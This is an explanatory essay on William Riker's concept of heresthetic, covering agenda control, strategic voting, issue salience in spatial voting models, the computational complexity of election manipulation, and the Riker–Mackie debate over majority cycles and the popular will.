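# Heresthetics, Framing and the Strategic Introduction of New Issues

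## What is heresthetic, and how does it differ from persuasion?

Heresthetic is the art of winning a collective decision by changing which options people vote on, in what order, under what rules, and with which issues in mind. The American political scientist William H. Riker coined the word in the early 1980s from a Greek root meaning to choose or elect. He distinguished it from rhetoric, or persuasion, which changes what people believe or want. Heresthetic can turn a losing position into a winning one without changing anyone's mind. The best-known way to do this is to raise a new issue that splits people who had voted together. Psychologists and survey researchers, working mostly independently of Riker, have studied the related subject of framing, which is how the wording or emphasis of a question changes the answers people give.

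Riker (1920–1993) spent most of his career trying to give political science a mathematical theory. Bueno de Mesquita and Shepsle (2001), in *William Harrison Riker*, credit him with bringing into the discipline both game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and social choice theory, the study of how a group's decision follows from its members' preferences. According to *William H. Riker and the postwar Political Science* (Damiani 2026), he became chairman of political science at the University of Rochester in 1962 and built the field's first doctoral programme centred on formal modelling. In 1961 Riker had suggested that legislative strategy, which most writers treated as "a mystical art", might prove to be "a science with quite coherent rules" (quoted at the head of a later essay, *An Intellectual Odyssey*). Heresthetic roughly grew out of that hope, although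 by the 1980s Riker was calling strategy an art again, but one that a theorist could study.

In *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making*, Riker (1984) described heresthetic as the "successive invention, revision, and elimination of alternatives". Rhetoric, he said, converts people by argument, while heresthetic arranges the situation "so that others accept it willingly". His 1996 definition, quoted by Körösényi (2010) in *Stuck in Escher's staircase. Leadership, manipulation and democracy*, says instead that even people who would rather not go along are "compelled by the structure of the situation" to do so. Both descriptions are probably right, because a voter can freely choose the better of two poor options after someone else has made sure no good one was available.

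The people who use heresthetic are usually those who expect to lose, because a side with a safe majority has no reason to change the question. Riker drew that lesson from the Constitutional Convention of 1787, where the opponents of letting Congress choose the president kept proposing other methods until one passed.

Riker's devices fall into three types. Agenda control means deciding which options come to a vote, in what order and by what procedure. Strategic voting means voting against one's true preference at one stage to get a better result at the end. The third is manipulating issue dimensions, which are scales along which the options differ and on which each voter has a preferred point. Körösényi finds five devices in Riker's writings because he lists new alternatives, new issues and voting procedures separately, but the exact number matters little.

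### Majority voting with two options and with three

With only two options, majority voting is hard to fault, because the option that more people prefer wins and nobody gains by voting insincerely. McLean (2019), in *Precursors to Public Choice*, cites Kenneth May's 1952 proof that simple majority rule is the only procedure that treats all voters and both options alike, works for any set of preferences, and responds in the right direction when a voter changes sides.

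A third option spoils this. The natural way to extend majority rule is to look for the option that beats every other in one-to-one majority votes. Theorists call it the Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician. But there may not be one. Take three voters and three options:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
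| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Every option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, which is called a majority cycle. Each voter's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when the rankings are combined.

Suppose a chair puts two of the options to a vote and then sets the winner against the third. If A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B meets C first, B wins and then loses to A. If A meets C first, C wins and then loses to B. The option left out of the first vote always wins, so a chair who knows the rankings can make any of the three win by choosing the order of the votes.

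The chair's power in the last paragraph depended on everyone voting sincerely. Under the first voting order, sincere voting makes C win, and C is voter 1's last choice. But voter 1 can look ahead and vote for B over A in the opening round, despite preferring A. B then beats C, and voter 1 gets a second choice instead of a third.

Cycles cannot arise when the options can be placed on a single line and voters' preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each voter has an ideal point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Suppose five councillors must set a budget, and their ideal figures are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 million. The councillor who wants 30 is the median voter, with as many colleagues above as below. If preferences are single-peaked, the councillors at 10, 20 and 30 prefer 30 to any higher figure, and those at 30, 40 and 50 prefer it to any lower one.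 So 30 beats every other figure, which makes the median voter's favourite the Condorcet winner. Duncan Black published the general result in 1948. The three rankings in the table are not single-peaked on any line, because the middle option would have to be nobody's last choice, and each of A, B and C is ranked last by someone.

Körösényi remarks that if politics always had only one issue dimension, leaders would have little to do except follow public opinion to the median. With two or more dimensions, however, usually every option would lose a majority vote to some other option, a finding Riker took from the theorist Richard McKelvey.

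### Pliny and the three-way vote

The oldest case in this literature comes from the Roman Senate, which in 105 CE had to decide what to do with the freedmen (former slaves) of the consul Afranius Dexter, who had died violently. Nobody knew whether his household had murdered him or had killed him on his own orders. Pliny the Younger, a senator and lawyer, proposed releasing the freedmen after interrogation. The other two proposals were to banish them to an island and to put them to death.

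Pliny told the story in a letter to the jurist Aristo, asking whether he had acted properly. In Roman Letters' English version of *To Ariston*, the senators who favoured banishment sat with those who favoured death, so that together they could defeat release before settling their own differences. Pliny demanded three separate counts. He argued that two camps with incompatible policies should not pool their votes merely because both disliked a third. He compared the two-stage vote to the games, where a gladiator who draws a bye waits to meet the winner of an earlier fight. Pliny had a stake in the procedure, since release was his own proposal and had the largest following. He granted that separate counts might let it win, but said this was no concern of the people casting the votes.

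The letter gives no figures. Purely as an illustration, Whitton (2010), in *Pliny, Epistles 8.14*, suggests 45 per cent for release, 25 for banishment and 30 for death. These shares make it easy to see why the procedure matters. I also assume that supporters of release and supporters of death would both rather have banishment than the opposite extreme.

- In two stages, release loses 55 to 45. Banishment then beats death 70 to 30, because Pliny's camp now votes for it.
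- In a sincere three-way count, release wins with 45.

Banishment is the Condorcet winner here, and a three-way count would have buried it. (The Roman Letters translation has the supporters of release outnumbering the other two camps combined. That cannot be right, since Pliny would then have won under either procedure. McLean and Whitton both take them to have been the largest group without being a majority.)

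Pliny got his three-way count but still lost. The senator who had proposed death withdrew the motion and backed banishment, and his followers did the same. Pliny liked to think that the fairness of his demand had convinced the man. His other guess is more believable, that the man feared release would win if the supporters of death and banishment voted separately. Pliny had used agenda control, and the senator and his followers defeated it by voting strategically. Banishment would then have carried by 55 to 45, although one historian complains that Pliny never makes the result clear. Whitton argues from the order in which Pliny numbers the proposals that banishment won. McLean agrees and adds that the manipulation and counter-manipulation had cancelled out.

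Vasić (2023), in *Did Pliny the Younger Attempt to Rig the Vote*, thinks Pliny was wrong to invent a procedure in the middle of a meeting, but credits him with probably being the first person to stumble on single-peaked preferences. That credit seems generous, because although Pliny did remark that release is closer to banishment than death is, he mainly argued that the three proposals had nothing in common and had to be judged separately. Robin Farquharson developed the modern analysis in *Theory of Voting* (1969), which uses the case as its running example, and Riker took it up in his 1986 book on political manipulation.

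### Magnuson and the nerve gas

Pliny manipulated the procedure, whereas Riker's favourite example of the third device involves changing what the vote is about. As Körösényi retells it, the US government planned to move nerve gas from Okinawa across Washington State under an agreement with Japan, and everyone expected the Senate to approve. Warren Magnuson, a senator from Washington, offered an amendment to block the shipment.

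Magnuson argued that the president, in making his agreement with Japan, had ignored the Senate's right to approve it beforehand, and the amendment passed. The more obvious argument was the danger to people along the route, but a local hazard seldom moves senators from elsewhere. A senator from the other end of the country might care very little about a train in Washington State but a good deal about presidents who bypass the Senate.

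On this account, Magnuson had few allies on the first dimension, local safety, but a majority on the second, the powers of the Senate, and he didn't need anyone to change position on either. This rests on a judgement about what would have happened without the constitutional argument. A roll call shows how senators voted but not why, and some may have disliked the gas all along.

### Where the line with persuasion blurs

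Pliny's scheme and his opponent's reply could both work without anyone changing how they ranked the three sentences. But in Magnuson's case, senators had to start seeing a shipment as a question about their own powers. They did so because Magnuson argued that it was one, so making an issue matter more may take persuasion.

Riker never quite settled how heresthetic differs from persuasion. Tulis (1991), in *Comment*, quotes two of his formulations, which make different claims. In one, from 1983, heresthetic manipulates "the structure of tastes and alternatives", which seems to include tastes among the things a heresthetician may change. In the other, conviction is "at best secondary or not involved at all". Riker's presidential address is similarly inconsistent. When the Connecticut delegate Roger Sherman switched sides in 1787, Riker called it "a remarkable instance of persuasion" and in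 the next sentence attributed it to rhetoric and heresthetic together. Tulis also objects that Riker's work on the ratification of the Constitution tends to reserve rhetoric for winning citizens' votes for delegates and to classify the other parts of winning as heresthetic. If he is right, the distinction depends more on the task than on the technique.

Körösényi goes further, arguing that heresthetic changes preferences as well as options. In his view, once a leader has changed which issue people judge by, their old ranking of the options no longer holds, so it makes little sense to treat preferences as fixed before politics begins. He reports that critics, including the political theorist Gerry Mackie, think such techniques change only the context of a decision and not the preferences themselves, and he answers that there are no preferences without a context.

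Much of this quarrel comes from the word "preference", which can mean a ranking of the options on the table or the values and beliefs underneath it. Magnuson's colleagues may well have changed their ranking of "ship" and "block" while keeping every opinion they held about nerve gas and the Senate. A workable test is whether the manoeuvre would still have changed the result if each voter's beliefs and values had stayed fixed. If so, it is heresthetic. Pliny's three-way count passes, at least until his opponent sees through it. A speech convincing senators that the gas was deadlier than they had thought would fail, and counts as rhetoric. Magnuson passes if his colleagues already believed that presidents must consult them and he only reminded them of it. He would then have changed the issue's salience weight, which is how much it counted when they compared the options. If he first had to convince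 them that the president had overstepped, he was using both rhetoric and heresthetic.

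## How can a new issue turn a majority into a minority?

Political scientists describe moves like Magnuson's with a spatial model, which places voters and options on the same issue dimensions. When only one issue matters, voters back whichever option is nearer. With two issues they must weigh a small disagreement on one against a large disagreement on the other, and this is where the salience weight comes in. Take a voter whose ideal point is (x, y) and a party at (a, b), and let the second issue have weight w relative to the first. The voter's weighted squared distance from the party is

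(x − a)² + w(y − b)²

and the voter prefers the party for which this number is smaller. If w = 0, the second issue does not count at all. If w = 1, the two issues count equally.

Theorists had usually held voters' positions fixed and moved the options, and Riker (1990) gives two examples in *Heresthetic and Rhetoric in the Spatial Model*. In Anthony Downs's model of elections, the parties shift towards the median voter. In McKelvey's model, an agenda-setter moves motions step by step towards a goal. Raising w changes how voters measure their distance from the options, while both voters and options stay where they are.

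### Five voters and two parties

Suppose the first issue is taxes and the second is a planned airport. Party L, at (−1, −1), wants higher taxes and no airport. Party R, at (1, 1), wants lower taxes and the airport. If voters prefer the party at the smaller weighted squared distance, a voter at (x, y) who gives the airport weight w relative to taxes prefers L when x + w·y is negative.

| Voter | Ideal point | x + w·y | Choice at w = 0 | Choice at w = 1 |
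|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−2, −1) | −2 − w | L | L |
| 2 | (−1, 2) | −1 + 2w | L | R |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | −1 − w | L | L |
| 4 | (1, 1) | 1 + w | R | R |
| 5 | (2, 1) | 2 + w | R | R |

On taxes alone, L wins 3 to 2. L is at the median of the five tax positions (−2, −1, −1, 1 and 2), so R cannot beat L by changing its tax policy. At best, R can copy L and tie.

But R can talk about the airport. Voter 2 agrees with L about taxes but badly wants the airport, and so switches to R once w exceeds 1/2. R then wins 3 to 2, though no voter or party has changed position on either issue.

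The threshold depends on how strongly a voter feels about each issue. A voter at (−2, 1), who cares more about high taxes and less about the airport, would stay with L until w reached 2. R should therefore look for an issue on which some of L's lukewarm supporters hold strong views.

*Modeling the effects of changing issue salience in two-party competition* (Feld, Merrill and Grofman, 2014) shows that majorities can alternate between two candidates whose positions stay fixed if voters change how much weight they give each issue. Feld, Merrill and Grofman apply this analysis to the 2000 US presidential election. They describe candidates as persuading voters to give an issue more weight, but do not address how the persuasion works. Their model is useful because it separates changes in weights from changes in positions, which a vote count alone cannot do.

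### L's reply and what it costs

L's obvious reply is to support the airport too. If L moves to (−1, 1), each voter is equally far from both parties on the second issue, so w drops out of the comparison. L wins 3 to 2 on taxes again, however much people care about the airport. Humphreys and Garry (2000) prove more generally in *Thinking About Salience* that if two candidates differ on only one dimension, changes in salience cannot affect the vote between them.

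Aragonès and Ponsatí (2022), in *Shocks to issue salience and electoral competition*, reach a similar conclusion from a model in which both parties have policy goals of their own. When an issue suddenly becomes salient, both parties move towards the median voter's position on it. In the example, the median position on the airport is 1, which R already holds, so only L has to move.

The move takes L further from two of its three supporters. At w = 1, voter 1's weighted squared distance from L rises from 1 to 5, and voter 3's rises from 0 to 4. Both still prefer L to R, so L loses no votes as long as there are only two parties and everyone votes. But suppose a new anti-airport party takes L's old position at (−1, −1). It wins voters 1 and 3, R keeps voters 4 and 5, and L, which used to win, comes last with only voter 2's support.

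R can also exploit the disappointment without a new party. If w remains 1 and R moves to (0, 0.5), a compromise on both issues, voter 3 is 3.25 from R and 4 from L. Voter 3, who once agreed with L about everything, now votes for R, and R wins 3 to 2. L's reply has worked only until R's next move, as one would expect from McKelvey's finding about two dimensions.

L might do better to move only halfway, to a neutral position on the airport at (−1, 0). There it keeps voter 2 for any w below 4/3 and upsets voters 1 and 3 much less. This may be why parties under pressure on a new issue often take a vague position on it.

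### When the move works

R succeeded because the airport issue divided L's majority. Humphreys and Garry show which voters such an issue can move. The midpoint between the two options is (0, 0) in the example. A voter on L's side of the midpoint on both issues prefers L however the issues are weighted, and a voter on R's side on both always prefers R. Only cross-pressured voters, who side with one party on one issue and its opponent on the other, can switch. If a majority is on L's side on both issues, R cannot win by making the airport more important to voters.

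The issue must also divide L's supporters more than R's own, which makes it a wedge issue. If voter 5 is replaced by someone at (2, −3), who wants low taxes but hates the airport, this voter leaves R once w exceeds 2/3. R now wins only while w is between 1/2 and 2/3, and above that L wins again, 3 to 2. A campaign can therefore lose by making its chosen issue too important. Humphreys and Garry, and Feld and colleagues, both find cases where raising an issue's weight first helps a candidate and then hurts.

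The new issue must also become important enough to voters. Whether campaigns can make it so is an empirical question, but researchers can estimate how much such a change would matter. In *How much does issue salience matter?*, Adams, Merrill and Zur (2023) used surveys from the 2017 and 2019 British elections to estimate how heavily voters weighed three issues: general left-right ideology, European integration and income redistribution. They then varied each weight from half to double its estimated value while holding all positions fixed.

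The projected vote shares typically moved by two to five percentage points. The largest reported change was for the centrist Liberal Democrats in 2019, who rose from 13.1 to 18.2 per cent as the left-right weight increased, while the governing Conservatives lost 2.2 points. A shift of that size could decide a close election but would not rescue a party that was far behind. Producing it also requires a fourfold increase in the weight, which seems like a lot for one campaign to achieve.

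Finally, the other side must be unable to match the new position or suppress the issue. Matching is harder for a real party than for one in a spatial model. Adams and colleagues cite research finding that voters barely revise their view of a party when it publishes a new manifesto, and rely more on what it did in office. When voters do notice a change, they often conclude that the party has no principles or is just chasing votes.

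To bury the issue, L has to keep w low. Adams and colleagues describe the political scientist Bonnie Meguid's account, in which established parties respond to a newcomer's issue by ignoring it, adopting the newcomer's position or openly opposing it. Open opposition tends to raise the issue's salience, so L should avoid an argument about the airport if it can. A governing party may also be able to keep the issue off the timetable or send it to a committee.

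These conditions help address Nurmi's objection, in *On Riker's Theory of Political Succession* (1983), to Riker's account of how rulers lose power. Riker thought losers try to win either by proposing a new alternative or by raising a new issue dimension. A new alternative can work without a new issue. In one of Nurmi's examples, option a leads option c by four first choices to three, until a supporter of c proposes an option d that takes two of a's four.

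Nurmi objected that this account fits any outcome. If the rulers fall, a historian can nearly always find a new issue that arose around that time, and if they survive, the historian can say that their opponents had not yet found the right one. The theorems show that manipulation is possible, but not that anyone will manage it. Nurmi suspected that Riker would largely agree, since Riker offered an interpretation of political change and not a way to predict it.

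The objection is a good one, but the spatial model rules some things out. If a new issue broke up a majority as in the example, the defectors must already have disagreed with their side about it, and must have begun to care more about it before they left. Historians can look for evidence of both, even in a case as large as slavery in American politics before the Civil War.

Parties do not always want an issue that cuts across the existing camps. *Divide and Diverge* (Bonomi 2024) models two identical parties that care only about power and value each additional bit of it less than the last. Both would rather have a secure share than alternate between landslide wins and landslide defeats, so both benefit from a divide that sorts voters into two firm camps across many issues at once.

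Under certain assumptions, the divide that suits both parties best is the combination of issues on which voters' positions vary most. In a 2024 survey of American voters, Bonomi found that this combination almost matched the difference voters saw between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, with an angle of only 3 degrees between the two.

This limits Riker's account, but only if losing parties keep some power. In the five-voter example, the winner takes everything, so R gains nothing from having two loyal voters and has good reason to break up the camps.

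### Where should a group with a new issue stand?

R was an established party, and some voters already had strong views about the airport. A small group raising an issue nobody else has thought about is in a weaker position, because the others may shut it out. Lageschulte and Nishimura (2026), in *Disenfranchisement in Spatial Voting Games*, study this problem using votes in which a group's members decide who may remain. Exclusion could mean losing the vote, or just having one's views treated as outside acceptable debate.

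In Lageschulte and Nishimura's main example, everyone stands somewhere on a left-right line except for one group, such as scientists who want action on an urgent problem. Lageschulte and Nishimura predict the population's decision using the centre of the yolk, which is the smallest circle that touches every median line. A median line has at least half the voters on it or to one side, and at least half on it or to the other side. Before the scientists arrive, the outcome is the median of the left-right line, at (0, 0).

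If the scientists stay neutral between left and right, they pull the outcome straight up, say from (0, 0) to (0, 1), and every voter on the line is then further from it than before. A left-wing voter at (−3, 0), for example, goes from 3 away to about 3.16 away. All of the original voters would therefore vote to exclude the scientists, and the vote would succeed unless the scientists had a veto.

Suppose the scientists ally with the left instead, and the outcome moves to (−1, 1). The same left-wing voter is now only about 2.24 away from it, and accepts the new issue for the sake of the move to the left. To stay in, the scientists need the outcome to be closer than the old one to the pivotal voter on their chosen side, whose support completes a majority.

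Lageschulte and Nishimura also find that a group wanting the most movement on its issue should ally with the side whose pivotal voter is more extreme, because a voter further from the centre gains more from a given left-right shift and will accept more of the new policy in return. Once the alliance forms, however, a majority may vote to exclude people at the far left or right who were safe when there was only one dimension.

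The advice against neutrality rests on a strong assumption. Lageschulte and Nishimura describe a society with no prior commitments on the new issue, but they place all the original voters at exactly zero on it, so each of them dislikes any action. People who have never thought about a problem may instead be open to acting on it. If some of them resembled voter 2, who was keen on the airport from the start, a neutral group could have many allies. The model also assumes that voters look only one vote ahead.

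### Searching for the winning issue

With two issues and five voters, R could find its best move by hand. *Manipulating Elections by Selecting Issues* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) examines how hard the search is in general. In its model, a manipulator who wants a particular candidate to win knows where every voter and candidate stands on a list of issues, and chooses which issues voters will consider. Voters weigh the chosen issues equally, ignore the rest, and support the candidate whose positions are nearest their own.

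In one example, every voter wants universal healthcare and environmental regulation, and a slight majority also wants to restrict immigration. One candidate supports healthcare, regulation and immigration, and the other opposes all three. The first candidate wins in a landslide if voters consider all three issues, but the second wins narrowly if they consider only immigration.

Lu and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving every case would also yield fast methods for a huge family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. The problem is hard even with only two candidates, or with a single voter choosing among many candidates. If the common belief is right, no fast method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the largest possible vote in the two-candidate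 case.

Yes-or-no issues are somewhat easier. Finding the best set of issues to promote is still hard with two candidates, but the manipulator can always get at least half of the largest possible vote by promoting the single issue that wins the most voters. To see why, let h be the number of voters who agree with the candidate on that issue. Any set of k issues then contains at most kh agreements between voters and the candidate. Each supporter must agree with the candidate on at least k/2 of the issues, so no set can win more than 2h voters.

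The problem is also tractable when the number of issues is small and fixed. Ten issues give 1,023 possible sets, which an ordinary computer can check almost instantly, but forty issues give more than a trillion.

Lu and colleagues also tried a simple method that keeps adding whichever issue gains the most voters and stops when no addition helps. On randomly generated elections with fewer than five candidates and positions anywhere on a scale, it typically produced at least about 80 per cent of the highest possible vote.

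Real campaigns can rarely erase an issue completely, so a more realistic model lets them adjust the issues' weights. *Election Control by Manipulating Issue Significance* (Estornell, Das and colleagues, 2020) studies such a model, with a limit on how far the manipulator may change the weights. The problem is again NP-hard with two candidates and yes-or-no issues, even without that limit. But it is tractable with few voters, because a computer can check, for each possible group of voters, whether any allowed weights would win over the whole group. The five voters in the example form only 31 groups.

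A large electorate can behave like a small one if many voters share the same opinions. *Manipulating Elections by Changing Voter Perceptions* (2022) studies a manipulator who changes what voters believe about the candidates' positions, which is rhetoric rather than heresthetic. It shows that the manipulator's problem is intractable when opinions are diverse but easy when voters fall into a few echo chambers.

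A candidate may instead keep the issues fixed and look for the position that wins the most votes. Cleveland, de Keijzer and Polukarov (2025), in *Optimal Candidate Positioning in Multi-Issue Elections*, draw a ball around each voter that reaches as far as the nearest existing candidate. A new candidate wins every voter whose ball contains their position, so the best position is where the most balls overlap. Against a single opponent, this position is always close to the opponent's, and the difficulty is finding which direction to move from there.

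Finding that point is NP-hard when the number of issues can grow without limit. For a fixed number of issues d and n voters, Cleveland and colleagues give a method whose running time grows as n to the power d + 1, and a much faster one for two issues. The general method is quick for three issues but impractical for ten, where a thousand voters would require roughly 10³³ steps. They suggest that real elections may depend on only a few issues because voters have limited attention, in which case the relevant problem is the easier one with few issues.

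### What computational hardness protects against

Researchers studied these problems partly because they hoped elections would be safer if manipulations were hard to compute. NP-hardness gives some protection against a fast program that finds the best manipulation in every possible election, however many issues there are.

Hardness is a property of the worst cases, which may look nothing like real politics, so it tells us little about any particular election. According to *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (2025), several experimental studies have found that computers can often solve practical instances of hard election problems efficiently. A manipulator also doesn't need the best answer. R needed one extra voter, so any issue that supplied one would have been enough. With a dozen issues to choose from, a campaign, or an AI system working for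 one, could try every combination.

The better protection against manipulation is that real manipulators know and control less than these calculations assume. Lu and colleagues assume that the manipulator knows every voter's position on every issue, while a real campaign relies on polls, which cover a sample of people and a limited list of questions. They also assume that the manipulator can decide what voters will care about, which no campaign fully controls.

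Their rival candidates also keep fixed positions, when in practice they would change position or raise issues of their own. *A formal model of party competition with salience* (Kurella, 2025) is more realistic because it lets parties choose both their position on a second issue and how much to emphasise it. R's airport campaign looks much less certain to succeed once L can respond with a campaign about something else.

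## Does manipulation show that there is no will of the people?

After R's airport campaign turned L's majority into a minority, it is hard to say which party the five voters really wanted. Riker thought political decisions were generally like this, and in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) he concluded that it is a mistake to look for the will of the people in the result of a vote. Gerry Mackie, his most determined critic, says this view "approached the status of orthodoxy" in political science.

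By populism Riker meant the belief that whatever the people want, as a body, should be policy, and that people are free when their wishes are law. He called his own alternative liberalism. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Different voting rules, all of them fair, can pick different winners from the same preferences.
2. Majority preferences can form a cycle, and voters often don't notice because they never compare every pair of options.
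3. Politicians can manipulate results by controlling the agenda or voting strategically, and outsiders can seldom tell when they have.
4. A vote therefore cannot reveal a popular will, and populism tells governments to obey a command that nobody has given.
5. Elections can still remove bad rulers, and that is enough to justify democracy.

Riker wrote that populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty" (quoted in Ingham 2013, *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*).

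The third step is weaker than Riker needed. He held that "unmanipulated outcomes are meaningless because they cannot be distinguished from manipulated ones" (quoted by Econlib). But as Dowding (2006) remarks in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, a man who didn't catch what his wife just said cannot conclude that he never knows what she says. Dowding thinks Riker sometimes reasoned this way, but that his main claim does not need this argument. That claim rests mostly on the first two steps.

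### The same voters, different winners

Mackie, in *A long, dark shadow over democratic politics*, gives an example with 100 voters and three candidates:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | C | B | A |
| 25 | B | C | A |

If the candidate with the most first choices wins, A wins. If the top two go to a runoff, C beats A by 60 to 40. But B would beat either of them head-to-head, so B is the Condorcet winner. B also wins the Borda count, which gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. The scores are 125 for B, 95 for C and 80 for A.

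B looks like the best choice here, but a rule that always makes the best choice is hard to find. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method can turn every set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions. The method must put x above y if everyone does, it must not let one person dictate the result, and it must rank x against y using only how people rank those two (the independence of irrelevant alternatives). Riker inferred that every result depends on the rule as well as on the voters.

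Mackie would give up independence and use the Borda count, which partly reflects how far down a voter ranks an option. Dowding illustrates a drawback of this with a reception where the caterer will serve only one drink. Five guests from the business school rank six drinks in the order beer, coffee, water, tea, milk, pop. Four theologians put beer last and keep the rest in the same order. Beer beats coffee 5 to 4 in a vote between the two, but coffee wins the Borda count by 40 to 25.

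Suppose the organiser wants alcohol and adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka to the list. The business school ranks them just below beer, and the theologians rank them below everything else. Beer wins by 61 to 56, although nobody has changed their ranking of the original six. If the theologians see what is happening, they can undo this agenda control by voting strategically, as in Pliny's Senate. They pretend to like beer least of the ten drinks, and coffee wins again by 56 to 45.

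Dowding concludes that no rule has an obviously better claim than the others to express the general will. That seems right for the reception, but it doesn't follow that votes never express a general will, since all the usual rules would agree on many questions. If nine voters in ten want a policy more than any alternative, it wins under all the rules in Mackie's example. Bet On It's *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy* criticizes Riker for taking almost no interest in opinion research, and cites the minimum wage as a policy whose popularity is hard to doubt.

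Even when majority preferences form a cycle, voting can still rule out some options. In *Public Choice Defended*, the law professor Saul Levmore imagines three equal groups who rank four options ABCD, BCDA and CADB. A, B and C form a cycle, but D loses to each of them. Pairwise majority votes would never end with D, whereas a dictator might choose it. Levmore thinks that narrowing thousands of possibilities to a few that can win a majority is quite an achievement. The voting rule also matters. In Mackie's example, counting only first choices elects candidate A, who loses to both rivals one-on-one.

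### Was there a cycle in 1787?

Riker thought cycles had shaped some of the most important decisions in American history, including how to choose the president. At the Constitutional Convention, where each state had one vote, the original plan had the national legislature elect the president. Gouverneur Morris and James Wilson of Pennsylvania led the delegates who wanted a president independent of Congress. On 19 July they and the small states replaced legislative election with electors chosen by the state legislatures, but five days later the Convention restored legislative election.

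On 24 August John Rutledge of South Carolina proposed that the two houses elect the president by joint ballot. This would help the large states, whose many members in the lower house could outvote the Senate, where all states were equal. Rutledge's motion passed, and Morris then moved to use electors instead. Riker finds his cycle in these votes:

| Result | Date | States |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative election beat electors | 24 July | 7 to 4 |
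| Joint ballot beat legislative election without one | 24 August | 7 to 4 |
| Electors tied with joint ballot | 24 August | 4 to 4, with two delegations divided |

Because of the tie, the votes do not form a complete cycle, which would have required a majority for electors over the joint ballot. Massachusetts was absent for the tied vote, and earlier the same day it had opposed a motion for electors chosen by the people. If it had been present and again voted no, electors would have lost 5 to 4, making the joint ballot the Condorcet winner of the three. The results are still inconsistent in a weaker sense, since electors tied the joint ballot but lost to an option that the joint ballot beat.

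The month between the votes also matters. A cycle is a pattern in one group's preferences at one time, and majorities can reverse without a cycle when the voters change. By late August William Paterson and Oliver Ellsworth, who had led the small states in July, had gone home. James McClurg of Virginia had left too, and his colleague John Blair kept changing sides. Riker explains one of Maryland's votes by guessing that a delegate had left the room.

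The options also differed slightly. Under the July proposal, state legislatures would choose the electors, while Morris's August motion left the method open. The July motion for legislative election did not specify whether the houses would vote jointly. Riker stresses that the delegates kept revising their proposals, but he treats different versions as one option when he assembles the cycle. Mackie (2003), in *More of Riker's cycles debunked*, argues that the reversal, the tie and the cycle all disappear once these similar options are treated as distinct.

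The votes fit a simpler story about a new issue, in which Rutledge seems to have split his own side by accident. New Jersey, a small state, supported legislative election in July. After Rutledge's motion revived the quarrel between large and small states, Jonathan Dayton of New Jersey said he "could never agree" to a joint ballot, and his state voted for electors.

The Convention then sent the question to a committee of eleven. Riker counts at least seven of its members as sympathetic to Morris's coalition, and Mackie also says that supporters of electors dominated the committee. Riker thinks an apparent deadlock gave Morris a second chance, whereas Mackie argues that the Convention was not deadlocked and simply gave the job to people who favoured electors.

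The committee's plan answered several real objections. Distant states had complained about the cost of sending electors to the capital, so electors would now meet in their own states. Small states got extra weight in the number of electors, and an equal say if no candidate won a majority. When Rutledge tried to bring back legislative election by joint ballot, he lost 8 to 2, with one delegation divided. A different committee might have found another plan that could win, but it is hard to call the outcome arbitrary given that margin.

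Riker has better evidence of manipulation in an earlier episode. On 17 July, when the plan still had the legislature electing the president, the Convention dropped its ban on a second term. McClurg then proposed that the president serve during "good behavior", effectively for life. The motion failed by six states to four. James Madison noted that many of its supporters probably wanted to alarm those who favoured a president dependent on the legislature, and he later estimated that no more than three or four delegates sincerely supported it. At least ten delegates must have voted yes to carry four states, so Riker infers that six or more voted strategically.

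The manoeuvre linked election by the legislature to an unpleasant choice between a president who schemed for re-election and one who could never be replaced. Over the next nine days, delegates adopted electors and then rejected a ban on second terms, but restored the ban after returning to election by the legislature. Neither the manoeuvre nor these votes required a cycle in majority preferences.

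If delegates voted insincerely in July, Riker's cycle is also harder to prove, because historians cannot simply read the delegates' preferences from the roll calls. Dowding reports a general version of this point from Mackie, who argues that a manipulator has to know roughly what others want, so Riker cannot say both that manipulation is everywhere and that preferences are unknowable. Riker could answer that Morris knew his colleagues better than any historian can, but that would concede that the preferences existed and that people in the room could discover them.

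### How common are cycles?

Mackie's *Democracy Defended* (2003) scrutinizes the other published cases in the same way, including disputes over slavery before the Civil War and the Powell and Depew amendments in Congress. According to Dowding, critics say that Riker's school searched nearly three thousand years of politics and found only a dozen or so examples of agenda manipulation. Mackie argues that in each case the manipulation either didn't happen or is supported by very weak evidence. He accepts that people try to manipulate agendas, but thinks professional politicians are too canny to fall for it. Pliny's opponent, for example, did not fall for it. Dowding calls this historical work the best part of the book, but finds Mackie less convincing on the theory.

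McLean reviewed the dispute in 2008 and concluded that none of the reinterpreted stories shows an actual cycle, but that the main ones show a second issue dimension that left room for manipulation. The second dimension matters more to heresthetic than a cycle does. R's airport campaign changed the winner even though it involved only two parties and so could not produce a cycle. Mackie's corrections weaken Riker's claim that politics is chaotic more than his claim that a new issue can break a majority.

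Levmore accepts Mackie's history for the sake of argument but thinks Congress is a terrible place to look for cycles. Members usually vote yes or no on one motion at a time, and the rules make it hard to bring back a defeated option. Parties and committees also limit what reaches the floor. Levmore expects cycles to be more common in families, classrooms and primaries with many candidates. He admits that this is mostly intuition, so it cannot establish that cycles are frequent. But because Congress restricts which options come to a vote, the absence of cycles from its record is weak evidence of whether members' preferences would cycle if every option did.

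Ingham adds that Mackie confuses cyclical preferences with groups that keep switching between options. A committee whose preferences form a cycle can still settle on one option. Mackie cites laboratory committees that reached stable decisions, but the experimenters had given them preferences with no Condorcet winner, so their stability doesn't show that a majority would have opposed each alternative.

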